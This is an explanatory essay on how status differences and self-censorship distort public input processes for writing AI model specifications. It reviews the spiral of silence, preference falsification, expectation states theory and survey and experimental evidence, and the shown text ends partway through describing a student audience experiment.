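# Status and self-censorship when the public is asked how AI should behave

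## How the public is asked about AI behaviour, and why people hold back

AI companies and public bodies sometimes ask citizens or users how an AI model should behave. These public input processes can be surveys, online votes on short statements, weekends of discussion or assemblies that meet for several days. The organisers may use the results to write or revise a model specification, a written statement of how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

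Self-censorship, when people withhold or soften their views because of how others may react, can distort what the organisers hear. So can differences in status, the standing that others grant a person in a group. People with more status may speak more and have more influence than their arguments alone would earn. Others often infer status from gender, race, education, income or expertise.

A sentence in a model specification can affect many conversations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that Anthropic's document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the behaviour of the company's model, Claude. In an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered the public's preferences through an online platform, turned them into a constitution, and fine-tuned a language model (trained it further)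 to follow it. OpenAI argues for public debate in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. What counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and on value judgements, so people would still need to argue about them even if models were cleverer.

Some of the questions are broad. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records an invitation to about 1,000 Americans: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Other questions concern a single reply. For example, a user might ask for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and treats a reply that opens with ethical questions as a violation of the Model Spec, but a member of the public might well disagree.

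Political content is harder. If one user wants a persuasive leaflet for much lower immigration and another wants one for open borders, should the chatbot write both, write neither, or add counter-arguments to each? OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the Model Spec and found that the gaps clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People have reasons to be careful about what they say on these subjects. Listeners may well assume that someone who says the chatbot should write the anti-immigration leaflet also agrees with it.

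### Four formats

In an individual survey, each person answers alone. For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts with four candidate replies per prompt, and asked them to rank the replies and explain the ranking. Participants could not respond to one another, but OpenAI saw their answers and then released the dataset for other researchers, so even a private survey has an audience of a kind. One effect of that audience is what survey researchers call social desirability bias, the gap between a person's true answer and the answer they give because it looks better.

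Statement voting is an online format in which participants submit short statements and vote on those of others without replying to them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* describes the platform that Anthropic used. Statements run to fewer than 140 characters, and the software sends them semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. Everyone can read the statements, usually without the writer's name, and see a map of the opinion groups as it forms. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* presents the lack of direct replies as a defence against trolling. It also reports about ten voters for each person who writes a statement, so a small minority supplies the options for everyone else. Writing a statement exposes a person somewhat more than voting, which exposes them very little.

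In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the topic in small groups, questions experts, and answers the questionnaire again in private. James Fishkin originated the format in 1988, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Participants speak in front of their small group, whose other members can reply, and organisers often broadcast parts of the event. But Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, compare the final questionnaire to a secret ballot, because the answers are confidential and no group has to reach a verdict or a consensus.

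Members of a citizens' assembly have to reach a result together. *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, from the British participation charity Involve, calls for at least 40 members, at least 30 hours of meetings and recommendations that members agree collectively. According to DemocracyNext's practical guide, *During the assembly*, members draft recommendations in small groups, revise them several times and then vote on each one. A recommendation needs 75–80% support. Members may vote by raising their hands, which lets everyone in the room see how each person voted and argue with them. Researchers, observers and journalists often attend the plenary sessions, which can intimidate members, according to the guide. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* gathered close to 300 examples of public deliberation by groups that represent a cross-section of society.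 In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) has proposed an assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

Exposure to other people also brings information, so the most private format is not necessarily the best and could still collect poor answers. *The Deliberative Citizen*, a review of theory and evidence, lists what theorists hope for from discussion: a more empathic view of others, a better-informed perspective on public problems, and a broader understanding of one's own interests. Someone answering a survey alone gets little of this. OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, for instance erotica without considering children's safety.

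### Five points at which an opinion can be lost

Someone might think a chatbot should write persuasive text for any legal political party, including those most people dislike. That opinion has to pass through many steps before it reaches a model specification.

A person may never take part. OpenAI's survey required participants to read English, which the company listed as one cause of selection bias. Fishkin and Luskin found that people who attended deliberative polls were older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stayed away, but only slightly. A person may also take part without speaking, which in Polis would mean voting without writing a statement. Or they may speak but change what they say, for example from "any legal party" to "the main parties, with a warning label".

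People who do voice an opinion can still be ignored. In a discussion, the group may move on, then perhaps take up the point ten minutes later when somebody else makes it. In statement voting, a statement may be shown to few people. The Polis software prioritises statements that divide participants, because these help it sort people into groups, so how many people see a statement depends partly on the early votes.

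Finally, whoever writes the summary may drop the opinion. An assembly that follows DemocracyNext's threshold leaves out a recommendation with 70% support, and Involve asks for a minority report only "where relevant". OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and set aside some proposed changes for reasons of principle or feasibility. Any summary leaves things out, and a company can have good reasons to refuse a popular rule, but omissions do harm when readers cannot tell that they happened, or when the dropped views belong mostly to one kind of participant.

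In an assembly, an opinion can be lost at any of the five points. A survey has no group that could ignore a respondent, so which opinions are lost depends only on who answers, what they write and what the analyst keeps.

### The spiral of silence

The best-known theory of why people fall silent comes from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher. It began with the West German election of 1965, when, as AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* recounts, the two main parties stayed level in voting intentions while expectations about the winner swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann concluded that expectations had shifted because one side had been talking more.

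Her 1974 article "The Spiral of Silence" argues that people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining or losing ground, using what she called a quasi-statistical sense. They talk readily about their own view if they believe it dominates or is spreading, and say less if they believe it is losing ground. The confident side is therefore heard more often than its numbers warrant, and observers overestimate its size. A few more people on the other side then go quiet, and the process repeats with fewer of them speaking.

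Noelle-Neumann predicted that when a person thinks a view leads now but will lose later, the expected loss, rather than the current lead, decides whether the person speaks. She also predicted that if the public misjudges the balance of opinion, the side whose support people overestimate will display its view more in public.

Her main measure was the train test, a survey question about whether the respondent would discuss a contentious issue with a stranger on a long train ride. Critics call it a weak proxy for whether people actually speak up. AURA Lab lists other objections: the theory relies on one motive, when personality and involvement in the issue also matter; committed activists speak up whatever the climate of opinion; and people may care more about the views of those close to them than about the national mood. Surveys have since tested the theory's central prediction many times,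 with mixed results.

The objection about close groups is especially strong in a public input process. If participants in a small discussion group are afraid of anyone, it is probably the other people at the table. Through the quasi-statistical sense, they can judge the group's opinion from nods, frowns and raised hands, and the opinion map in Polis shows it more exactly. Participants may also arrive with little idea of what the public thinks about chatbots. They may then rely on what they know of a related dispute, and treat a question about AI and immigration as a question about immigration.

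### How far speech can misstate opinion

The visible share of a view is the share of expressed opinions that it makes up, as opposed to the share of people who hold it. Let p be the share of people who hold the view, and suppose that its holders speak at r times the rate of everyone else. Then:

visible share = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose 45 of 100 people think a chatbot should write political leaflets on request, and the other 55 disagree. If 40% of the 45 and 60% of the 55 speak up, 18 people speak for the view and 33 against it, so support appears to be 35%. Both sides then react to what they have heard. If the speaking rate falls to 30% among the 45 and rises to 65% among the 55, an average of 13.5 people speak for the view and 35.75 against it. Apparent support drops to 27%, although nobody has changed their mind.

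In terms of odds, the visible odds of a view equal r times its true odds. If both sides hold back equally, the visible share is therefore still right on average, even if only a fifth of each side speaks, though it is noisier. But a view that 60% of people hold will appear to be the minority view if its holders speak at less than two-thirds the rate of everyone else.

Whether the spiral continues until a view disappears depends on how strongly people react to the apparent majority. In a toy model, r equals the visible odds raised to some power k, so two sides that look equal in size speak at equal rates. With k at 0.5, a 10% fall in the visible odds lowers r by about 5%, and the 45% view settles at a visible share of about 40%. With k at 0.8, it settles near 27%. Once k reaches 1, the share no longer settles, and the view drops out of conversation except among people who would speak in any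 climate. Evidence that people react to the apparent majority therefore doesn't establish a runaway spiral unless it also shows that the reaction is strong enough.

The losses at the five points compound in the same way, so together they can distort the result even if none would seem alarming by itself. If people who hold a view get through each point at 0.9 times the rate of others, they get through all five at 0.59 times the rate, and a view held by 45% of people appears in the summary as the view of 33%.

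An organiser who knows r can reverse the calculation to find p. But nobody can work out r from the discussion alone, because r depends on which side the silent people are on, so someone has to ask them privately.

### Saying what one does not believe

Someone who expects trouble for speaking honestly may pretend to agree instead of staying silent. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification, which means stating in public a view that differs from the one held in private. In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argues that people weigh three things when they choose what to say: the effect of their words on the outcome, the reward or punishment they expect from others, and the discomfort of being untrue to themselves. In a large group, one person's words hardly affect the outcome, so the choice depends mostly on the other two.

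People strike this balance differently, so each has a threshold, the share of others who must openly support a position before it becomes worth joining them. In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran gives the example of ten people whose thresholds for open dissent are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person dissents regardless, which brings dissent to 10%, but nobody else joins because the next lowest threshold is 20%. If one person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, that person joins and dissent reaches 20%. This prompts the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten dissent openly, although private opinion has hardly changed. The example implies that two assemblies with nearly the same private views could send an AI company opposite recommendations.

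Falsification also reduces a view's apparent support more than silence does. If 10 of the 45 people in the earlier example keep quiet and everyone else speaks, 35 of the 90 speakers support the view, or 39%. If those 10 argue for the other side instead, the share falls to 35 of 100, or 35%.

Kuran was at least as interested in the arguments people withhold as in the preferences they hide. When people hide a view, they also hide their reasons for it, so others never hear those reasons. Over time, private opinion may move towards the publicly expressed view because people hear no arguments against it. Organisers of public input processes often want the reasons more than the votes. OpenAI, for example, used participants' written justifications to check whether the crowd supported the intent behind a proposed change.

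Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what most others in the group think or do. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the term in a 1931 study of student attitudes. The usual illustration is a confusing lecture at which nobody asks a question. Each student keeps quiet out of embarrassment but assumes the others are quiet because they understand. An assembly could make the same mistake when voting on a rule about political content. Even if seven in ten members would privately let the chatbot write both leaflets, every member could raise a hand for a ban because each of the seven assumes the others are more cautious.

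The students in the lecture hall misread the majority, but people in a spiral of silence may be right that they are outnumbered. Publishing a count of people's private views should lead them to speak up if they hold back only because they are mistaken about what others think, but it would confirm the fears of those who really are in the minority.

### Status and expected competence

Some people say little even in friendly groups where nobody has made threats. By the 1950s researchers had observed that small groups of strangers with no appointed leader soon formed a ranking in which a few members did much of the talking. Joseph Berger and colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain such rankings. Their 1972 article "Status Characteristics and Social Interaction" extended the theory to groups whose members differ in visible ways.

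The theory covers groups that share a task, care about doing it well, and think it right to take one another's contributions into account. Members do not yet know who is good at the task, so they guess from what they can see. A trait such as gender, race or education works as a status characteristic when the wider culture rates people in one category as generally more able than people in another. It affects the group when members differ on it, or when it seems relevant to the task. The theory relies heavily on Berger and colleagues' assumption that people will apply the trait unless something shows it to be irrelevant. In a group judging chatbot replies, for example, being a man would count as a sign of ability unless something showed that gender had no bearing on the task.

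Members combine these cues into a rough expectation of how well each person, including themselves, will do. These expectations influence who gets chances to speak, who takes them, how favourably others judge a contribution, and who gives way in a disagreement. Each of these effects makes the expectations look correct. People who are invited to speak do so, get practice and approval, and seem competent. When nobody expects much of someone, that person contributes less, and the group learns nothing that would correct its expectation.

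A less educated participant may stay silent because they honestly think the others will do better, so this account doesn't require anyone to be afraid or ill-intentioned. In a discussion about AI, the cue could also be technical expertise. A software engineer knows more than the rest of the table about what a chatbot can do, so it makes sense for the others to listen on that point. But whether the chatbot should write the immigration leaflet is a question of values, on which the engineer has no special standing. The theory implies that the engineer's influence will carry over to that question anyway, unless a moderator or somebody else breaks the link.

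Formats differ in how much they reveal about participants' status. In a face-to-face group, people can see or hear nearly all the signs of each other's status. Anonymous voting on written statements hides most of these signs, although spelling and vocabulary still reveal some. A person who answers a survey alone has nobody present to defer to.

### The objection to reasoned speech

In the 1990s the political theorists Nancy Fraser, Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young raised a related objection to deliberation itself. They criticised the hope that people can set aside their social positions and decide by the better argument.

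Fraser's 1990 essay "Rethinking the Public Sphere" describes the clubs and debating circles in which educated Europeans were supposed to talk as if they were equals. In Fraser's account, "protocols of style and decorum" governed these discussions, and the protocols were marks of status. Acting as if everyone were equal therefore helped those who already had the right manners. Fraser thought it was usually better to discuss the inequalities openly.

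Sanders argued against deliberative democracy in the 1997 article "Against Deliberation". Levine, who teaches civic studies, quotes its central observation that some citizens are "better than others at articulating their arguments" in rational terms. These citizens appear to be already behaving democratically, so those who speak in other ways lose standing for reasons that sound democratic. Sanders did not think lessons in argument would be enough, since listeners may discount certain speakers however good their reasons are. She proposed testimony instead, in which people describe their own perspective without having to present it as a view that everyone shares.

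According to Scudder's (2015) review of critics of deliberation, Young and Sanders both held that allowing only rational argument favours people in power, including white men, and shuts out those who rely on emotional speech or rhetoric. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also questioned the demand that citizens set aside particular loyalties and look for a common good. People in a comfortable position can easily mistake their own perspective for the general one and hear everyone else's as special pleading. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as political communication alongside argument.

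This could affect a model specification. One participant might say that default settings should preserve users' epistemic autonomy, while another describes how her father, who has dementia, believed everything a chatbot told him about a candidate. A summariser can copy the first statement almost unchanged into a list of principles, but has to work out what rule the story supports, and may not bother if hurried. Yet the story may contain better evidence about what goes wrong. On this view, the loss happens after the person has spoken, so it wouldn't show up in a count of speaking turns.

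Fishkin and Luskin answered that deliberation need not be so narrow. Their definition requires participants to consider arguments on their merits, whoever makes them and however they put them, but not to think in any particular style. Moderators in a deliberative poll encourage the diffident and restrain the talkative. As evidence, Fishkin and Luskin then had only their own impressions and those of participants, most of whom denied that a few people had dominated the discussion. This support is weaker than it seems, because if expectation states theory is right, members who expect others to know better would find unequal influence natural and would not report it. Testing their answer required measuring domination, as later researchers did. Domination here means movement of a group's average opinion towards the view that its advantaged participants held at the start. Advantaged participants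 are those with higher status on some stated measure, such as men or people with education above the median.

### Four causes of one silence

One member of the small group discussing the two leaflets arrives thinking that the chatbot should write both. She says nothing for an hour, then nods when the group recommends that it write neither. An observer could not tell why from a full transcript.

A participant who keeps quiet in a discussion of how AI should behave is censoring herself only if she still holds her view, would have liked to defend it, and fears the others' criticism. She may instead have deferred to the others because she thought they were better placed to decide. She may be indifferent. Fishkin and Luskin remark that the typical survey respondent has barely thought about a political question before the interviewer asks it, and the same is surely true of how chatbots should treat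 political leaflets. Or she may have heard a good argument and changed her mind, which is the purpose of holding a discussion.

The four causes do lead to different predictions once someone looks beyond the transcript.

| Cause of the silence | Her final answer in private | If others could not identify her | If she could not tell who had status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of criticism | Her original view | She speaks up more | Little change, unless she fears the high-status members in particular |
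| Deference | Her original view with less confidence, or the view of high-status members | Little change | She speaks up more and follows others less |
| Indifference | No opinion, or one that shifts from day to day | Little change | Little change |
| Persuasion | A new view, with reasons for it | The new view stays | The new view stays |

Real people will not fit neatly into single rows. Someone can be half persuaded and half worried, and a person with no strong opinion will need very little fear to keep quiet. The predictions still show how much a given kind of evidence can settle. A confidential questionnaire before and after the discussion can separate fear from persuasion, because participants' private answers change if they are persuaded but not if they are only afraid to speak. It is much less useful for separating persuasion from deference, since both can move private answers towards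 the view of the advantaged participants, who may have had more information or better arguments. To tell persuasion from deference, a researcher has to keep the argument the same and change who appears to be making it.

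## Surveys on who speaks up

Surveys can reach people who stay quiet in public, so researchers have used them to test the spiral of silence theory since the 1970s. The researchers ask respondents what they think about a disputed subject, what they believe most people think, and whether they would talk about it in front of others. If the theory is right, people who believe they are in the minority should be less willing to talk.

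### The train question

Noelle-Neumann's *The Spiral of Silence* draws on West German surveys, mostly from 1971 and 1972, with 1,000 to 2,000 interviews each. They covered twelve topics, including abortion law, capital punishment and unmarried couples living together. Interviewers measured willingness to talk with the train test, which asked respondents whether and how they would join a conversation among train passengers. Noelle-Neumann later accepted that the train might not suit every country and moved the scene to a rest stop on a five-hour bus trip, according to McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory*.

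One of the clearest results came from people who expected West Germany to become socialist. In August 1972, 53% of those who welcomed this would discuss it with other passengers, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger. The worried group was larger, with 388 respondents against 229, but at those rates about 109 of the worried and 121 of the hopeful would join the conversation. The hopeful were 37% of the two groups combined but would make up 53% of those talking.

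Noelle-Neumann checked whether the hopeful simply cared more about politics, and found the same gap among politically interested respondents (67% against 43%) and uninterested ones (34% against 16%). She did not break the gap down by age, which could matter because younger respondents were readier to talk in general and may also have liked socialism more.

Results on two topics went against the theory. Minorities of 17 to 25% opposed the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw or wanted the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss to have more influence, and they were at least as willing to talk as the majorities who disagreed with them. Noelle-Neumann argued that a long struggle can reduce the losing side to a hard core who no longer mind isolation. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any talkative minority could be a hard core.

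### The average effect

Later surveys produced conflicting results. Fuchs and colleagues (1991), in *Determinanten öffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, ran a German survey to test the central hypothesis and found that people's readiness to speak was unrelated to whether they thought they were in the majority. *The spiral of silence hypothesis* analyzed opinions on arms control and the chance of nuclear war in 11 countries and found that people in the minority talked about the subject more often. In *Perceptions of Opinion "Climates" and Willingness to Discuss the Issue of Abortion*, a 1986 survey of 432 residents of Madison, Wisconsin, people who shared the national majority's view were more willing to talk to a stranger, but the pattern did not hold for another way of expressing an opinion.

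A meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate, is a better guide than any single study. In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled 17 surveys with about 9,500 respondents. The correlation between perceived support and willingness to speak was about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10.

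Suppose half of all respondents would speak up and half believe they are in the majority. A correlation of 0.10 then means that 55% of those who believe they are in the majority would speak up, compared with 45% of those who believe they are in the minority. At these rates, if everyone judges correctly which side is larger, a view held by 45% of people will make up about 40% of the opinions expressed.

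| Estimate | Correlation | Speaking rates, perceived majority and minority | Visible share of a view held by 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan, all studies | 0.05 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 43% |
| Matthes and colleagues, all studies | 0.10 | 55% and 45% | 40% |
| Matthes and colleagues, largest effect | 0.34 | 67% and 33% | 29% |

These shares are probably too low, because people often misjudge which side is larger. If a fifth of each side misjudges this, the visible share in the middle row rises from 40% to 42%. The rates also give little reason to expect a runaway spiral. If they describe a settled state, the 0.10 correlation matches the milder case of the earlier toy model (k at 0.5), and even the 0.34 correlation is below the level at which a view disappears.

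The relationship was strongest when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about obtrusive issues, which are those people meet in their own lives and not only in the news. Most other differences between studies had no detectable influence. Matthes and colleagues found that the relationship was no weaker online than offline, and that it did not vary with the number of people listening or with how researchers measured willingness to speak.

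*The Spiral of Silence Theory in the Digital Age* (2026), a narrative review of the literature from 2005 to 2025, concludes that people now face several opinion climates at once and may speak in one online setting while staying silent in another. The review doesn't include a new meta-analysis, so the 2018 estimate is still the best available average.

### Snowden and Reddit

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone and email records on a large scale. For the Pew Research Center study *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'*, Hampton, Rainie and colleagues (2014) asked 1,801 American adults whether they would join a conversation about the revelations in various places. Other Pew polls had found the public divided, with 49% saying the leaks served the public interest and 44% saying they harmed it.

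The study's best-known result is that 86% of Americans would discuss the subject in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it there. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the 86% includes anyone willing to talk in at least one of four physical settings. The gap is still large for each setting alone, with willingness ranging from 66% at work to 75% at a family dinner, compared with 43% on Facebook and 41% on Twitter. Some of the reluctance to post may have nothing to do with being outnumbered, since an employer can find a post years later.

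Perceived agreement mattered most at work. Hampton and colleagues report that the odds of people saying they would join a discussion there were 2.92 times as high if they thought their co-workers agreed with them. The ratio was 1.91 on Facebook, 1.90 at a family dinner and 1.42 at a restaurant with friends. Ratios of odds can make the effect look larger than it is. If half of the people who didn't think their co-workers agreed would speak, a ratio of 2.92 means that about three-quarters of those who did think so would. For the restaurant, the same calculation gives 59%.

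A public input process is more like the workplace than the restaurant in that participants do not choose who sits next to them. Unlike coworkers, they need never see each other again once it ends.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied groups of near-strangers on Reddit, a website divided into discussion communities called subreddits. They wanted topics that members considered acceptable but might still avoid. Existing posts would not include the avoided opinions, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, propose 20 controversial topics for each community and write two opposing views on each. They then asked active members which topics were relevant and appropriate.

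The survey produced 439 responses across twelve political subreddits. Participants who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. At that ratio, a view held by 45% of members would make up only 29% of the posts. Participants were also less likely to upvote posts expressing a minority opinion, even though an upvote is nearly anonymous and takes one click.

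Zhao and colleagues also found that 58.6% of active members of r/politics described themselves as liberal, while 74.4% of the content shared there leaned liberal. If silence alone explained the difference, everyone else would have to post at about half the liberals' rate, which is close to the survey's figure. But a few prolific liberals could also produce the difference, and the content consisted of links to news articles, whose slant may differ from the poster's own views.

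Participants were less willing to share minority views in subreddits with stricter moderation, and more willing in subreddits they saw as diverse. The researchers had expected active moderation to make people with minority views feel safer. The survey cannot show whether strict moderators deter dissenters or quarrelsome communities need strict moderators.

### Do the surveys measure silence?

Most of these studies rely on what people say they would do. Talking to an imaginary passenger carries no risk, so respondents may claim more courage than they have. Defenders of the theory reply that unrealistic questions make the effect look weaker than it is. In *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019) suggest this as one reason earlier work found small effects. They prefer to count real public acts, such as signing petitions and joining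 demonstrations.

The defence is statistically sound as far as it goes, because random measurement error shrinks a correlation. If the measures of perceived support and willingness to speak each had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in answers was noise, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.10. But if unrealistic questions were greatly reducing the measured effect, studies with better measures should have found a much larger one, and the 2018 meta-analysis found no such difference. Petitions and demonstrations are also imperfect measures, because taking part depends on having free time and being asked, as well as on courage.

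A correlation between believing that others agree and speaking up also doesn't show which causes the other. People who speak up may attract agreement or drive away those who disagree, and so come to believe they are in the majority. Interest and knowledge could make people both more confident that others agree and more willing to talk. In the Snowden survey, people who felt they knew a lot, or felt strongly, were more willing to join in.

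Following the same people over time helps somewhat with this problem. In *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, Matthes surveyed people about unemployment in three waves and estimated how changes in the opinion climate were related to changes in how much they expressed their opinions. The results supported the theory's dynamic account. A fixed trait such as extraversion cannot easily explain why one person's willingness to speak up changes between waves. But something else, such as interest in the subject, could have changed at the same time, and only an experiment that varies the audience can rule that out.

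Projection is perhaps the most awkward objection. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a question about what most people believe partly measures the respondent's own opinion. In January 1971, Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans about recognising East Germany as a state, and they were evenly split. Among supporters, 49% thought most people agreed with them and 19% thought most people disagreed. Among opponents, the figures were 57% and 8%. Much the same seems to have happened with Snowden. Americans were divided, but 74% said their close friends at least somewhat agreed with them. Some of that agreement must have been real, since people choose their friends.

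If both camps think they are winning, neither has much reason to fall silent. Noelle-Neumann could answer that the two sides had different expectations, whereas projection alone would have made them equally optimistic. When asked about the next twelve months, 70% of those in favour of recognition thought support would grow, while only 29% of those against it thought opposition would grow.

Thurre and colleagues instead compare how often the two actual camps speak, without asking people about the majority. This removes projection from the measurement. But they could not then tell from survey data which camp seemed to be the majority, so they proposed two opposite hypotheses, one for each side falling silent. A gap in either direction would therefore fit some version of the theory, although it could also have other causes, such as one camp being better organised.

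Finally, the theory's defenders argue that the average hides strong effects. According to Thurre and colleagues, an earlier reviewer judged that 28 of 32 studies had ignored timing or tested the theory at the wrong moment. Before opinion shifts, there is no pressure to fall silent, and afterwards people on the losing side may already have changed sides. The theory is also about moral controversies, but researchers have tested it on many topics that few people would lose friends over. The correlation of 0.34 and the Reddit results both support this argument.

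Three things weaken this argument. The largest of several subgroup estimates is usually too high, because chance helped make it the largest. Abortion is clearly a moral topic, yet it gave only mixed results in Madison. A critic could also fairly ask defenders to specify the right moment before they see the data. Still, an average over many topics is a poor prediction for any particular one. Some people might keep quiet about whether a chatbot should write jokes about religion, but probably nobody would about how long its answers should be. An organiser should therefore expect a small effect on most items and watch for a few large ones.

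### How many people say they hold back

Other surveys measure self-censorship directly, without naming a topic or an opinion. The longest series began in the United States in the 1950s, when the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked people whether they felt as free to speak their mind as they used to. Only 13% felt less free, although Senator Joseph McCarthy and others were hunting for communists and people were losing their jobs. In *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, Gibson and Sutherland (2023) found that the share had risen to 46% by 2020.

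There is a similar trend in Germany. Gibson (2025), in *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind*, cites German research in which the share of people who felt able to express their political opinion freely fell from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021.

The American question asks about change in how free people feel to speak. Someone who has never felt free can truthfully answer that they feel as free as they used to, while someone who still feels very free, but slightly less than before, will count as self-censoring. People may also understand "free to speak your mind" in different ways, as *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cautions.

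Gibson therefore also used questions about particular audiences. In a national survey from July 2022, 45.3% of Americans were at least slightly worried about expressing their political views to their immediate family, and 49.0% to close friends. Speaking publicly in the community worried them most. Only 23.5% had no worries about any of the five audiences, compared with 72.0% in a 1987 survey. The comparison is rough because the wording differed slightly and the 2022 figures include even mild worry, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a change of that size.

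Gibson and Sutherland suspect that people censor themselves because they worry about friends, family and neighbours. Fear of the state does not seem to be the reason. Washington University in St. Louis' *Free speech?*, an account of their research, reports that 40% of people who thought the government might ban some political activities censored themselves, compared with 41% of those who thought it would not. Gibson and Sutherland also found more self-censorship in years when supporters of the two parties disliked each other more, though the people who disliked the other side most did not censor themselves more than others.

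These numbers count people who feel constrained, whatever their opinions, so they aren't directly comparable to a correlation of 0.10, though they are much more alarming. Gibson points out that the bias depends on how strongly reluctance to speak correlates with views on policy. That correlation looks weak for the broad divide between left and right. In 2020 conservatives reported more self-censorship than liberals, but Republicans reported no more than Democrats, and by 2022 there was little difference across the ideological range. Half the public could therefore be holding back without much distortion between left and right, though the distortion on a single topic might still be severe.

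### Who holds back

Some people are more cautious than others about speaking up, whatever the subject. In 2005 Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan published the Willingness to Self-Censor scale to measure this trait. Respondents rate how far they agree with eight statements about keeping quiet when others would disagree. The researchers chose the statements using two groups of students, then checked them in four further samples, including 531 adults in Ohio and 726 across the United States (Stevens 2018, *Willingness to Self-Censor*). High scorers were shyer, more socially anxious and more afraid of criticism, and had lower self-esteem, but the scale was statistically distinct from measures of each of these traits.

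The scale's definition of self-censorship requires a person to believe that the audience disagrees, so someone who has no idea what the audience thinks cannot be censoring herself, however nervous she is. The trait matters for interpreting the surveys because an average effect of 0.10 could combine many people who hardly react to disagreement with a few who react strongly. Someone who scores high on the scale may still speak if the issue is important enough to her.

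In Noelle-Neumann's surveys, people of low status held back most. Across almost 10,000 respondents, 45% of men and 29% of women would discuss a controversial topic on the train. The figure was 47% for executives and senior civil servants, 28% for unskilled workers and 19% for farmers. It was 26% in households with the lowest incomes and 48% in those with the highest. If a room held equal numbers from those two income groups, 35% of the people willing to talk would come from the poorer one.

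American surveys of self-censorship show the opposite for education. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the share who censor themselves rises from 27% among people without a high school diploma to 34% among those who stopped at high school and 45% among people who have attended college. In the 2022 survey, Gibson again found that better-educated people, both Black and white, censor themselves more. Gibson suggests that they know more about which opinions are unacceptable and have more to lose by voicing them.

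Race and age do not fit a simple account of status either. In 1987, 23.1% of Black Americans and 12.8% of white Americans were reluctant to express their views to co-workers. By 2022, 43.9% of Black and 57.3% of white Americans were worried about doing so. In 1987 self-censorship was more common among older Black Americans, but by 2022 it was more common among the young of both races. White women held back slightly more than white men, while the reverse was true among Black Americans. Together, these characteristics predicted very little of who held back, so knowing a participant's age, race and education would hardly help an organiser guess whether she was holding back.

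The German and American results may both be right. They come from different countries, half a century apart, and several American patterns reversed in less time than that. The surveys also measured different things. Noelle-Neumann asked whether people would talk, and Gibson asked whether they worried about it. A lawyer may talk a great deal but choose her words carefully and withhold some opinions. A cleaner with no particular fear of criticism may still say little, assuming that the others know more. The Madison survey supports this reading, because knowledge and involvement directly affected people's willingness to speak, while education and gender affected it only indirectly.

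An organiser who asked participants only how worried they were might therefore conclude that the graduates needed the most help, even if they were doing most of the talking.

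## Experiments on audience and status

Unlike survey correlations, experiments can show whether an audience causes people to hold back. The experimenter randomly assigns people to answer alone or in front of others, or chooses at random who joins a group full of men. The people in each condition then differ beforehand only by chance, so a clear difference in what they say must come from what the experimenter changed.

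### The same questions with and without an audience

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested whether American students alter the opinions they express when other students might see their answers. The participants were 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California, at the Santa Barbara campus in 2019 and 2022 and the San Diego campus in 2023. They rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with ten sensitive statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery, trigger warnings and deportation. They also rated five less sensitive statements, for example that school uniforms reduce peer pressure over clothes.

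Half of the students read that other students would see only averages and that nobody, including the researchers, would connect their answers to their names. The other half read that about 200 students at their university would see their individual answers, and that the laboratory's records already contained their names. In San Diego, the screen also showed the student's first and last name. The threat was mild because the audience would be strangers who would read the answers later and could not reply.

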